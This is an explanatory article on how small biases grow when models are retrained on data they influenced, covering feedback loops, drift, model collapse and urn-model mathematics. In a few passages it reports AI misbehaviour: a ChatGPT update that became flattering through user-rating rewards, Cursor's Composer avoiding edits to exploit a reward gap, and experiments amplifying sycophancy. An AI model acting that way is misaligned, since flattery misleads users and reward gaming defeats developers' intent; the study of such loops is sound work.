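# When small biases grow in models retrained on data they have influenced

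## The retraining loop and what it means for a skew to grow

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training data. For language models, the programs behind chat assistants, that data once consisted almost entirely of text people had written for one another. It now also includes text from earlier models, people's ratings of those models' answers, and records of what happened after an earlier model helped make a decision. Each model therefore has some influence on what its successor learns. Researchers call this a feedback loop or, when most of the data is model output, a self-consuming loop.

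The loop matters because no model copies its data perfectly. A model may overuse a turn of phrase, lean slightly to one political side, or work a little worse for people with a certain accent. Retraining can remove such a fault, leave it unchanged, or enlarge it, and the fault's initial size is a poor predictor of which will happen.

### One round, step by step

Suppose an assistant answers every question with either a bulleted list or plain paragraphs. People answering the same questions use each style half the time, but the assistant uses lists 55% of the time.

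A round begins when the developer fine-tunes a model that has already learned from a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer then releases the assistant, and people ask it questions. The developer gathers a new training set from these exchanges, say 400 questions with the assistant's answers, and about 220 of the answers will be lists. The second round begins when the developer trains the next model on that set.

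If the new model reproduces the proportions in its data, it too will use lists about 55% of the time. But the share could differ, because the developer may have thrown out answers that users disliked, or the 400 saved answers may by luck contain 230 lists. The share also depends on how the model picks its output. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors, and pictures of health workers who could equally be either. A classifier that always gives the likeliest label will call them all nurses, while a model that samples labels at the rate in its data will label two-thirds of them nurses.

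### Three channels from one model to the next

The most direct channel is synthetic text, which is model output that becomes training material. The developer may collect it on purpose, as above, or pick it up by accident from the web. In the loop that Taori and Hashimoto formalise, each round adds to the dataset a batch of new human-labelled examples and a batch that the current model has labelled. Users who let a program tag their photos and then post them online would produce the second kind of data.

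Preference feedback is less direct. It records which of two or more answers a person or another program favoured. Developers often use these records to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any answer, and then adjust the assistant toward high-scoring answers. Suppose the assistant drafts two answers to each question, the developer keeps the one users prefer, and users choose the list in 60% of cases where the drafts differ in style. About 60% of the kept answers will then be lists, up from 55%, even though nobody intended to change the style.

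Loops of this kind already run in products. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI wrote that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and that this may have contributed in combination with other changes. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At one point the reward penalised bad edits but not clarifying questions. The model began asking questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

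The last channel is deployment-shaped data, whose content or collection depends on decisions made with the deployed model. It can operate without any model-written text. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gave them loans, and a hiring algorithm gets information only about the people the firm hired. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe an example in speech recognition: non-native speakers get worse service, some stop using the product, and the next version trains on recordings that include even fewer of them. The recordings are all of real people, so filtering out AI-generated material would not change the data. Pagan and colleagues also note that feedback can reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it.

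A model can influence its training data through more than one channel at once. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the developer first scores the current model on two groups of users. The group that the model serves worse then supplies fewer of the next round's questions, and the model writes the answers to all of them.

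### Skew, amplification, drift and lock-in

A skew is the difference between a trait's share in the data or outputs and a stated reference share. The assistant has a skew of 5 percentage points toward lists when the reference is human answers. An author has to state the reference because it can affect whether a model counts as skewed. Taori and Hashimoto compare a model with the original human-labelled data, so a model that labels two-thirds of the ambiguous health workers as nurses has no skew by their measure, though it would have a large one against an even split. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) plant a trait in a model and compare later models with that one. They score the trait from 1 to 100 and count a run as amplifying if the score is at least 15 points above its starting level in any cycle from the fourth on, so a trait that starts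 strong and stays at the same level does not count.

Amplification means that a skew grows, on average, from round to round. Drift is random movement of a share caused by finite samples, with no average direction. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives an exact formula for drift in a simple model of text where each round redraws M words at their current frequencies. If a word's share is now μ, its expected share next round is also μ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/M. With the assistant's 55% as μ and its 400 answers as M, the standard deviation, which is the typical size of one round's chance movement, is 2.5 percentage points.

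The following invented sequences give the percentage of lists over four rounds.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 55 | 53 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 50.6 |
| Persistence | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Drift | 55 | 57.5 | 56 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Amplification | 55 | 56 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 60.4 |

Each round multiplies the skew by 0.6 in the fading row and by 1.2 in the amplification row. Both rows show averages, and any actual run would vary randomly around them. The drift row shows a single run with 400 answers per round. The average of a great many such runs is the persistence row.

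Lock-in is a state that further ordinary rounds almost never undo. Either drift or amplification can lead to it. If each model learns only from the last one's output and merely copies its frequencies, a single round whose sample happens to contain no lists means that later models will never write one. Riis makes the same point about rare words. A loop can also lock in at a share between 0 and 100%, for example by returning to 95% lists after every small disturbance. Ordinary rounds exclude those in which a developer steps in with new human data or an older copy of the model.

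### Why a single run is not enough

The drift and amplification rows end a tenth of a point apart, and an observer who saw only one of them could not tell which process had produced it. Under pure drift, the share after four rounds of 400 answers has a standard deviation of about 5 points around 55%, so roughly one run in seven would finish at 60.5% or higher. The unevenness of the drift row does not identify the process either, because an amplifying loop that sampled 400 answers each round would look just as uneven.

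Parallel runs can distinguish drift from amplification. If ten copies of the loop start from the same model with different random seeds, their average final share will be near 55% under drift, with a typical error of about 1.6 points, and near 60.4% under the amplification in the table. Using a hundred copies cuts the error to around half a point. Running one copy for longer is no substitute, because drift alone can also take the share to 100%. Larger samples do help. With 10,000 answers per round, the scatter from sampling over four rounds falls to about 1 point, but the sampling formula leaves out randomness in training, such as the order of the examples.

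Roe and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on their predecessors' outputs, and in a few runs a planted trait grew strikingly. One such trait, a superstitious optimism, grew when planted with 24 examples but fell almost to nothing when planted with 26. The researchers then repeated some of the amplifying runs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines all the chance choices. None of ten repeats reproduced the growth in optimism, but five of ten reproduced the growth in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When the researchers also retrained the starting model, in which they had planted the trait, no repeat reproduced the original rise for either trait. The growth in optimism looks like luck. The sycophancy result suggests that one particular starting model had a real tendency to amplify the trait and that other models made by the same recipe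 did not. Repeating runs from a fixed model can therefore reveal a tendency in that model, but testing whether the recipe reliably produces that tendency requires repeating the whole recipe.

### Which data to keep and which weights to start from

A developer who retrains a model has to decide what to do with the old data. Each round can train only on data from the latest round (replacement) or on all data gathered so far, including the original set (accumulation). *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also lists a compromise, which limits computation by training each round on a sample from the accumulated pool. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that a model's error on test data keeps growing with the number of rounds under replacement but soon levels off under accumulation.

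Accumulation dilutes each new batch, which slows change in a skew without necessarily reversing it. If every batch is the same size, the newest one makes up one-eleventh of the pool after ten rounds, so a 5-point swing in it moves the pool by less than half a point. The share of original human data also shrinks every round unless the developer adds fresh data, meaning data that no earlier model in the loop has influenced. In a news-writing task, Wang, Cai and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the growth of a political skew but did not bring it back toward an even split.

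Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that many alarming results assume replacement, although existing web text remains available after a model is trained. This objection is strong for pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses text from the whole web. It is less strong for a product like Composer, whose developers train on data from the current version or one very close to it, because Jackson and colleagues consider older data harder to learn from safely.

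The developer must also choose which weights each round starts from. With a reset, every round starts from the same original weights, so a skew can pass to the next model only through the data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) does this in one of its set-ups, training a new copy of the base model each round on text from the previous model. With continued training, each round starts from the previous round's weights, so a skew can pass through the weights as well as the data.

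In experiments by Wang, Cai and colleagues, 55.9% of the news continuations written by a version of Llama 3.1 initially leaned right. After three rounds of training on its own text, the share was 71.4% with continued training and 64.9% with a reset. The experimenters also reduced the supply of left-leaning articles each round, but that accounts for only part of the rise. With the same reductions but human text instead of synthetic text, the shares were 59.8% and 60.9%, respectively. The tables give one number per round and no spread across repeated runs, so the difference between continued training and resetting is less certain than the rise itself.

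Roe and colleagues found a sharper contrast between continued training and resets when they trained on preferences. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of favoured and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The favoured answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original. Under continued training, traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Under a reset, traits grew in only one configuration, and that growth stopped after the second cycle. The set-up assumes that users always favour the newest model's answers, which creates a strong and steady push towards that model's traits.

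Both designs are in use. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model up to early 2025 that started from its predecessor's weights, but Cursor updates Composer's existing weights several times a day.

### Bias amplification and model collapse

Much of the research on these loops concerns model collapse, which is easily confused with the growth of a skew. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when models train indiscriminately on model output, the tails of the original distribution, where its rare content lies, disappear. Later papers used the term more broadly. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers, some about rising error and others about shrinking variety. For comparison with skews, the useful definition is the narrow one, a loss of rare content and variety in models trained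 repeatedly on model output.

A skew can grow without that loss. The assistant could go from 55% lists to 90% while its lists stayed as fluent and varied as ever. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to this in the small model GPT-2. Keeping 10% real articles in each round preserved text quality, while the share of politically centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. In the preference experiments of Roe and colleagues, the range of continuations with non-negligible probability at first widened as the trait strengthened, but the model's sentences became much shorter, so the text was still harmed.

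Variety can also disappear while the average skew stays the same. If 100 copies of the assistant drift under replacement until each has only one style left, about 55 will write only lists and about 45 only paragraphs, because drift leaves the expected share of lists at 55%. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same effect when a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from its previous fit. The curve's width shrinks toward zero while its centre wanders with no preferred direction.

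The causes also differ, though they can act together. Collapse of this kind comes from finite samples, which miss rare items. Amplification needs a systematic push, and Wang, Wu and colleagues isolated one in a simulation with 100,000 draws per round, enough to make sampling noise negligible. They began with data centred on 0.5 and an earlier model whose biased training data averaged 0.6. When they gave extra weight in each new fit to values that were likely under the previous model, the fitted curve moved toward 0.6 and narrowed over ten rounds. When they weighted every draw equally, the curve stayed in place. Larger samples would nearly eliminate drift, but they would not have prevented the movement toward 0.6.

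## Urn models and the test for whether a skew grows

A systematic push does not always make a skew grow, because the push may weaken as the skew gets larger, or change direction. Probability theorists have worked on this problem for a century using urns, imaginary containers of coloured balls in which each draw changes the odds of the next. An urn is a reasonable stand-in for a training set that accumulates data. Each ball is a training item, red balls have the trait of interest, black balls lack it, and balls never leave the urn.

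### The Pólya urn

Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the original urn model in 1923 as a simple model of contagion (Renlund, 2010, *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*). Someone draws a ball at random from the urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. In the example of the assistant that answers in lists or paragraphs, the draw is one answer from a model that copies the proportions in its data perfectly, and the added ball is that answer joining the data.

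An urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black. The next ball added is red with probability 0.6, which raises the red share to 7/11, and black with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 6/11. The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. Each later step also leaves the expected share unchanged, so the red share can drift in a single run, but the urn does not amplify the skew, and the average over many runs stays at 60%.

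In a single run, the red share drifts from 60% and eventually settles at a value that varies from run to run. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the classic theorem: if an urn starts with a red balls and b black balls, its red share converges, with probability 1, to a random value with a Beta(a, b) distribution. This distribution is a curve over the shares from 0 to 1 whose height at x is proportional to x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1). Its mean m is the starting share, a/(a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). For Beta(6, 4) the standard deviation is about 0.15, so final red shares of 45% or 75% are ordinary. Black ends in the majority in about 25% of runs, although it starts in the minority and nothing in the process favours it.

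With 600 red balls and 400 black, the mean is still 0.6, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.015. Black now ends up in the majority in roughly one run in ten billion. Early chance matters when the early dataset is small, and most of its effect comes quickly. After n draws from the ten-ball urn, the variance of the share has reached n/(n + 10) of its final value, which is half after 10 draws and 90% after 90.

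A rare trait's share can drift far from its starting value even in a large dataset, because the size of the drift relative to that value depends on how many items carry the trait. If 6 items in a million carry it, the expected final share is 6 in a million, but the standard deviation is about 41% of that. An unusual opinion or an obscure subject may appear in very few items even in a huge corpus.

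The urn also shows how much accumulation limits drift. If the assistant starts with 220 lists among 400 answers and adds one answer at a time, the standard deviation of its final share of lists is 2.5 percentage points. Under replacement, each round of drift has that standard deviation.

In a Pólya urn, the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains. Red, red, black has probability (6 · 7 · 4)/(10 · 11 · 12), and so does black, red, red. As Pemantle explains, the draws are therefore statistically identical to tosses of a biased coin whose bias was chosen once at random from the Beta distribution and then kept fixed. So an auditor who watches only one run, however long, cannot tell whether a stable 75% came from early luck or from a preference that was there from the start.

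### The feedback function

Real models do not copy their data perfectly, and developers do not keep every output. The urn model in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1980) can represent both effects, because it adds a red ball with probability f(x) when the current red share is x. The function f, called the feedback function, combines everything that happens between the current data and the next training item: what the model learns, how it picks its output, and which outputs are kept. In the earlier example, where users choose between two drafts and favour the list 60% of the time when the drafts differ, f(0.55) is about 0.60.

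*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the urn's applications, which include technology adoption, clinical trials, recommendation systems and predictive policing. In all of them, the chance of the next event depends on the history only through the current share.

The way the share moves follows from simple counting. Suppose the dataset has n items, so that n · x(n) of them are red. Let I be 1 if the next item is red and 0 if it is black. The new share is

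x(n+1) = [n · x(n) + I]/(n + 1) = x(n) + [I − x(n)]/(n + 1).

On average I equals f(x(n)). Calling the difference between I and this average "noise" gives

x(n+1) = x(n) + [f(x(n)) − x(n) + noise]/(n + 1).

The push is f(x) − x, the gap between the share among new items and the share in the existing data. The noise averages zero. Both have less effect as n grows, because each new item is a smaller part of the data.

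Recursions of this form are examples of stochastic approximation, which Robbins and Monro devised to find the root of a function from noisy measurements. At step n, a push moves the share by an amount proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so a persistent push in one direction can move the share any distance. Independent noise partly cancels, and the variance it adds at each step is proportional to 1/n², which has a finite sum. Once the dataset holds N items, the total variance from all future noise is at most 1/(4N). At 10,000 items, this gives a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, before any amplification.

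In the long run, then, one can ignore the noise and follow the push. Between n items and m items, the steps of size 1/(n + 1) add up to about log(m/n), using the natural logarithm. If t = log n serves as the clock, the recursion becomes the differential equation

dx/dt = f(x) − x.

This clock advances by the same amount every time the dataset doubles, whether from 1,000 items to 2,000 or from one million to two million. A theorem that Pemantle attributes to Michel Benaïm makes the approximation precise. If the equation starts from the urn's current share, the largest gap between its path and the urn's over any fixed stretch of the clock shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The theorem requires bounded noise, which an urn always has, and a feedback function that is never infinitely steep.

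The equation leaves a role for chance at the start. Franchini distinguishes an urn that begins with a few balls, where early fluctuations help determine the final share, from one whose initial population is a fixed fraction of its final size. In the second case, the starting share and the equation together determine the path.

### The slope test

Plotting the curve f(x) with the diagonal line y = x shows whether the share will rise or fall. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, new items contain more of the trait than the data does, so the share rises, and where the curve lies below, the share falls. The share can settle only at a fixed point, where the curve meets the diagonal. Hill and colleagues proved that the share does converge to a fixed point for any continuous f.

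The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether the share can settle there. Suppose the share in the data is 1 percentage point above the fixed point. If the slope is 1.5, the share among new items is about 1.5 points above it, which moves the data further away. If the slope is 0.6, the share among new items is only about 0.6 points above it, which moves the data back toward it. Hill and colleagues proved that, for feedback functions that stay strictly between 0 and 1, the share settles at a given fixed point with positive probability if the slope there is below 1, and with probability zero if the slope is above 1.

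Positive feedback leads to lock-in only if it is strong enough that a deviation in the data produces a larger deviation in the output. A slope of 0.6 is positive feedback, since more of the trait in the data produces more of it in the output, but the skew still fades. Franchini cites experiments on social influence in which a less appealing option lost an artificial head start even though people were following one another's choices.

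Noise prevents a share from settling on an unstable point, where it could otherwise stay in principle. In the proof that Pemantle sketches, noise has at least some minimum chance, at any stage, of moving the share away from the point by a distance of order 1/√n. Later noise is too weak to guarantee a return against the push, so the share also has some minimum chance of never coming back. Because the chance of such an escape stays above a fixed minimum at every stage, the share cannot settle there.

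This argument fails at 0 and 100%, where the noise vanishes. Renlund proved a separate result for these end points. If f has a slope above 1 at zero, the share of a trait present in the data does not tend to zero, provided the number of items with the trait keeps growing. Accumulation helps to meet that condition because the first examples never leave the dataset. Under replacement, they can be lost, so the trait can disappear whatever the slope.

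The test gives no answer when the slope is exactly 1. In the Pólya urn, f(x) = x, so every share is a fixed point and chance determines where the share settles. If f crosses the diagonal at a slope of 1 and then bends away from it, the direction of the bend determines whether a skew grows, and the share moves extremely slowly. A curve can also touch the diagonal from above without crossing it, which pushes the share upward on both sides of the point. The share can still settle there if it approaches from below and never passes the point. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, an earlier paper by Pemantle, shows that this depends on the ratio of the push to the remaining distance. If the ratio approaches a value below 1/2, the share can settle at the point because the gap closes more slowly than the noise dies down. If that value is above 1/2, noise eventually moves the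 share past the point, and the push carries it away.

### Three feedback functions

Three simple functions illustrate the cases. The first is the Pólya urn, f(x) = x. The second is a line, f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, which describes a loop where 60% of new items copy the current share and 40% come from people who use each style half the time. The line meets the diagonal only at 50%. In the third, each new item takes the colour of the majority in a random sample of three balls, drawn with replacement. The majority is red if all three balls are red or exactly two are, so f(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³. Training a model on the majority answer among its own samples has a similar effect.

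The majority function has fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100%. Its slope is 6x − 6x², which is 1.5 at 50% and zero at both ends. An even split is therefore unstable, and the urn ends with nearly all its balls of one colour. The table ignores noise and starts each loop at 55%.

| Feedback function | Slope at 50% | Share after 4 rounds of replacement | Share after the dataset grows tenfold under accumulation | Long-run share under accumulation |
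|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, f(x) = x | 1 | 55% | 55% | Random |
| Line, f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x | 0.6 | 50.6% | 52.0% | 50% |
| Majority of three, f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ | 1.5 | 73.7% | 65.1% | 0 or 100% |

In the majority urn too, the size of the first dataset affects how reliably the initial leader wins. With 6 red balls and 4 black, red's share starts 10 percentage points above an even split. If we treat f as a straight line near 50%, all future noise combined has the same effect as randomly shifting that starting share by about 11 points, so black wins in many runs. With 600 red balls and 400 black, the equivalent shift is only about 1.1 points, and red wins almost every time.

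Lock-in can leave a lasting minority. Franchini considers people who follow the majority of three with probability p and go against it otherwise. The slope at 50% is then 1.5(2p − 1), which exceeds 1 only when p is above 5/6. At p = 0.9, the loop settles at about 85% or 15%. In *Elephant Random Walks with Multiple Extractions and General Reinforcement Functions*, Podder and Roy (2025) prove a more general result for choices based on k past items. If people follow a rule with a probability between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(2k), and do the opposite otherwise, the share can settle at only one value, whatever the rule. For samples of three, that covers every p from 1/2 up to 2/3.

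### How fast a skew grows

Under replacement, a small deviation d from a fixed point with slope s becomes s · d after one round and s^k · d after k rounds. It grows exponentially if s is above 1.

Under accumulation, the recursion without its noise gives d(n+1) = d(n) · [1 + (s − 1)/(n + 1)]. Multiplying these factors together shows that the deviation grows in proportion to n^(s−1), so it doubles when the dataset grows by a factor of 2^(1/(s−1)). With s = 1.5, the deviation grows as the square root of the dataset's size and doubles when the dataset quadruples.

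| Slope | Rounds to double a deviation under replacement | Dataset growth needed to double it under accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14.2 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 32-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 2-fold |

At a slope of 1.1, a skew grows quickly for a developer who uses replacement and very slowly for one who accumulates. The slope test doesn't distinguish between the two because it concerns only the eventual outcome. Stronger feedback narrows the difference. The majority loop goes from 55% to above 90% in six rounds of replacement, while under accumulation it reaches 90% once the dataset has grown about 176-fold.

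This protection depends on the new batches becoming small relative to the accumulated data. If the dataset doubles every round, half of it is always new, and a slope of 1.5 multiplies the deviation by 1.25 per round. Growth is then exponential again, though slower than under replacement, where the deviation is multiplied by 1.5 per round.

Recovery can be just as slow. Pemantle discusses an urn devised by Bernard Friedman in which each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and some of the other. Even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the same colour and only 1 of the other, the urn converges to an even split. Pemantle notes that many people find this counterintuitive, and the slow rate of convergence explains why. The equivalent slope is 999/1001, or about 0.998, so halving a deviation would require the dataset to grow by a factor with 151 digits, which is far more than any real dataset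 could grow.

David Freedman's analysis of that urn, which Pemantle also reports, confirms the growth law and shows another threshold at a slope s of 1/2. The initial deviation shrinks as n^(s−1), while the random scatter from more recent draws shrinks as n^(−1/2). If s is between 1/2 and 1, the effects of early chance draws fade but remain larger than those of later ones. If s is below 1/2, the scatter from later draws eventually becomes much larger than the initial deviation, leaving almost no trace of how the urn began.

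The two ways of keeping data also differ when the slope is negative. Suppose a developer overcorrects, so that a 5-point excess of lists in one round produces a 7.5-point deficit in the next, a slope of −1.5. Under replacement, the deviation alternates in sign and grows, to an 11-point excess and then a 17-point deficit. Under accumulation, it shrinks toward zero because the old data offsets most of each overcorrection. Replacement is therefore stable only if the slope is between −1 and 1, while accumulation is stable for any slope below 1.

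A developer can estimate the slope by comparing new output with the data that produced it, but small samples are too imprecise. If the data is 5 points from a known fixed point, 400 new answers measure the output share with a standard error of 2.5 points, and the slope with an error of 0.5. Reducing the slope's error to 0.05, enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1 with some confidence, takes about 40,000 answers. Deliberately introducing a 20-point skew would reduce that number to about 2,500, at the risk of measuring a part of the curve where the slope is different. Franchini shows how to recover f from the path of an accumulating dataset as well, by adding to each share its rate of change per unit of log n, though noisy data requires a further statistical procedure.

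### Arthur's argument about early events

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to competition between technologies in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the potential adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each makes one permanent choice.

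As long as neither technology has much of a lead, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. If either technology gets far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the tastes of people who would naturally choose the other. Every newcomer then adopts the leading technology, and its lead keeps growing.

Suppose the critical lead is 10 adopters for either technology. Each starts with a 50% chance of locking in. If A happens to be 3 ahead after the first few arrivals, its chance is 13/20, or 65%, by the standard gambler's-ruin formula given in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. From an even start, one side locks in after 100 adopters on average, even in a market that will eventually have millions of users.

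Arthur drew four conclusions about such markets. The winner may be the worse technology. Nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone. Small events that would average out in other markets decide the result. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the loser changes nobody's choice, because the gap in usefulness keeps widening. None of this happens when popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites. People then switch to whichever option is behind, and in his symmetrical model the market divides evenly.

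In urn terms, Arthur's basic model has extremely strong feedback. A critical lead of 10 adopters is a large share of a small market and a negligible share of a big one, so as the market grows the feedback function approaches a vertical step at 50%. Pemantle describes a gentler version, also from Arthur's work, in which the chance of choosing a technology is proportional to its market share raised to a power α. The slope at an even split is then exactly α, and any α above 1 produces a monopoly. (With two possible outputs, sampling a model at a temperature of 1/α follows the same formula.)

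Arthur's historical cases are weaker than his mathematics. He suggests that the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol car owe their dominance partly to early accidents, though he advises caution about engineering claims in favour of steam. Each contest happened only once, so we cannot separate luck from merit in the result. His model shows that a dominant technology need not be the better one, but it does not show that any particular winner was inferior. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from popularity eventually run out. For one to dominate, the feedback has to remain strong at large market shares, and whether it does is an empirical question for language models as well as keyboards.

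### What the two-colour urn leaves out

A language model can produce far more than two outputs, and it does not store a separate count for each. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that adds each of the model's outputs to all the earlier data and retrains. It shows that the output frequencies in the dataset follow the same recursion as the urn, with a list of shares in place of x. The result holds for a model that fits its data to within a small fixed error. This is a substantial assumption, because the errors in a real network may be systematic and may be the source of a skew.

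Because traits share parameters, they can also affect one another. Suppose longer answers make the next model use more lists, and more lists make it write longer answers. Each trait has a slope of 0.8 and would fade on its own, but a 1-point deviation in either also adds 0.3 points to the other. If both are 1 point too high, each will be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 points too high in the next round's output, so the two grow together. With many traits, a table of all these effects, called the Jacobian matrix, replaces the single slope. Its eigenvalues are the multipliers for particular combinations of traits, and if one of them exceeds 1, some combination will grow. An audit that tests traits one at a time, holding the others constant, can miss this growth.

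A single trait's share must settle at a fixed point under accumulation, but Pemantle points out that the shares of several traits can cycle endlessly or follow chaotic paths. However, *Positive reinforced generalized time-dependent Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of strongly reinforced urns with many colours, every mixed equilibrium is unstable and one colour takes over.

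The urn adds one ball per draw, but a single piece of model output may be copied thousands of times across the web. Pemantle analysed an urn that adds a changing number of balls after each draw, all of the drawn colour. If that number stays bounded, the share never goes to 0 or 100%. If each addition is a constant fraction of everything already in the urn, one colour's share goes to 100%, even though f(x) = x and nothing pushes the share either way. A thousand copies of one answer therefore carry much more risk than a thousand separately sampled answers, because errors in identical copies cannot cancel out.

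The basic theory also assumes that f never changes, but in practice users' tastes, developers' filters and the training method all change. Suppose a change moves the fixed point of the mean-reverting line from 50% to 70% and leaves the slope at 0.6. Under replacement, a loop at 50% moves more than half of the way to 70% in two rounds. Under accumulation, the dataset must grow to 5.7 times its size at the time of the change before the loop has moved half of the way. Accumulation therefore slows the effect of good changes as well as bad ones.

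Finally, f can differ between models that look alike. Franchini studies urns whose feedback function is chosen at random at the start and then fixed. Some of the variation between runs then comes from chance within each urn, and some comes from differences between the urns' feedback functions, which more data will not remove. The sycophancy result of Roe and colleagues is consistent with this, so a slope measured on one model may not hold for another trained with the same recipe.

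## Random drift when each model learns only from the last one

Drift slows in a Pólya urn because the old balls dilute each new one. When each model learns only from the last one's output, no older data dilutes the new, so even models that copy their data perfectly eventually produce only one kind of output.

### One trait and one hundred items

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 training items have some trait. The model learns that share exactly and produces 100 new items, each with a 20% chance of having the trait. The developer discards the old items and trains the next model on the new ones. If the current share is p and the next is p′, the rule for n items is

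n · p′ ~ Binomial(n, p).

The expected share therefore stays at 20%. In a single run, though, the first round typically moves the actual share by about 4 percentage points, and the next round starts from that new share.

Once the share reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there. From any other share, there is some chance of jumping to one of these ends in the next round, so every run eventually reaches one. The expected share is still 20%, so 20% of runs must end at 100% and the other 80% at 0%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) plots 25 simulated runs with these same numbers, and each run heads to one end or the other.

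The product p(1 − p) measures how mixed the data still is. It is largest at an even split and zero at both ends. One round of sampling adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n to the share, which gives

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − [p² + p(1 − p)/n] = (1 − 1/n) · p(1 − p).

With 100 items, the expected product falls by 1% per round and halves in about 69 rounds. Twice the product is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ in the trait, so that chance falls from 32% to 16% over those 69 rounds. This is an average over runs, and some runs will have finished by then while others are still near an even split. Runs take about 100 rounds on average to finish. These times grow in proportion to n, so with 10,000 items the product takes about 6,900 rounds to halve.

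### How long a rare item lasts

A word that appears once in a thousand-word dataset has a 37% chance of being missing from the next dataset of the same size. The chance is also 37% for a word that appears once in a million-word dataset, because it depends on the number of copies. A word with five copies has only a 0.7% chance of being lost in one round.

Each original copy of an item is like the founder of a family line. In each round it has one descendant on average, but sometimes none and sometimes several, and the item survives as long as any of its lines does. Suresh and colleagues proved that an item seen m times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/k). An item seen 5 times therefore has at least a 39% chance of surviving 10 rounds.

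That floor is conservative. A tighter one replaces 1/k with g(k), where g(1) = 1 and g(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g(k)). For rare items, this tighter floor is close to the true probability, and it gives the five-copy item a chance of about 58%.

| Copies in the original data | 10 rounds: simple floor | 10 rounds: sharper estimate | 100 rounds: simple floor | 100 rounds: sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
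| 1 | 10% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 39% | 58% | 5% | 9% |
| 20 | 86% | 97% | 18% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% | 86% |

The table leaves out the size of the dataset because a bigger dataset protects an item only if it contains more copies of that item.

The proof covers a model that stores only word frequencies. Suresh and colleagues also tested the bounds on models that predict each word from the few words before it, and the bounds still held. Those models started from a collection of Wikipedia articles and generated a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per round. In such models, phrases tend to disappear before words do, so a distinctive phrase can be lost even when all its words remain. When Riis ran a loop of this kind on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction for ten rounds, rare word sequences vanished, and the model had to predict from shorter contexts, which made its text more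 generic.

### Borkar's proof

The argument with two end points applies to a single trait that is either present or absent. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves the same outcome for almost any kind of output, including images and whole trajectories. The proof uses martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value equals their current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

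If the next dataset is a random sample from the current model, then the expected average of any bounded measurement, such as brightness on a fixed scale, is the same next round as it is now. The average is therefore a bounded martingale, so by the martingale convergence theorem it settles to a final value with probability 1. That value may differ between runs.

Borkar then applies the theorem to a list of measurements that together fully determine the distribution of outputs. If every measurement settles, the distribution must settle too.

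The distribution can settle only when all its probability is on a single output. As long as two or more outputs have positive probability, the next random sample will usually change their proportions. The loop therefore converges to one output, and which one depends on chance. With a fixed number of samples per round, this happens in a finite number of rounds.

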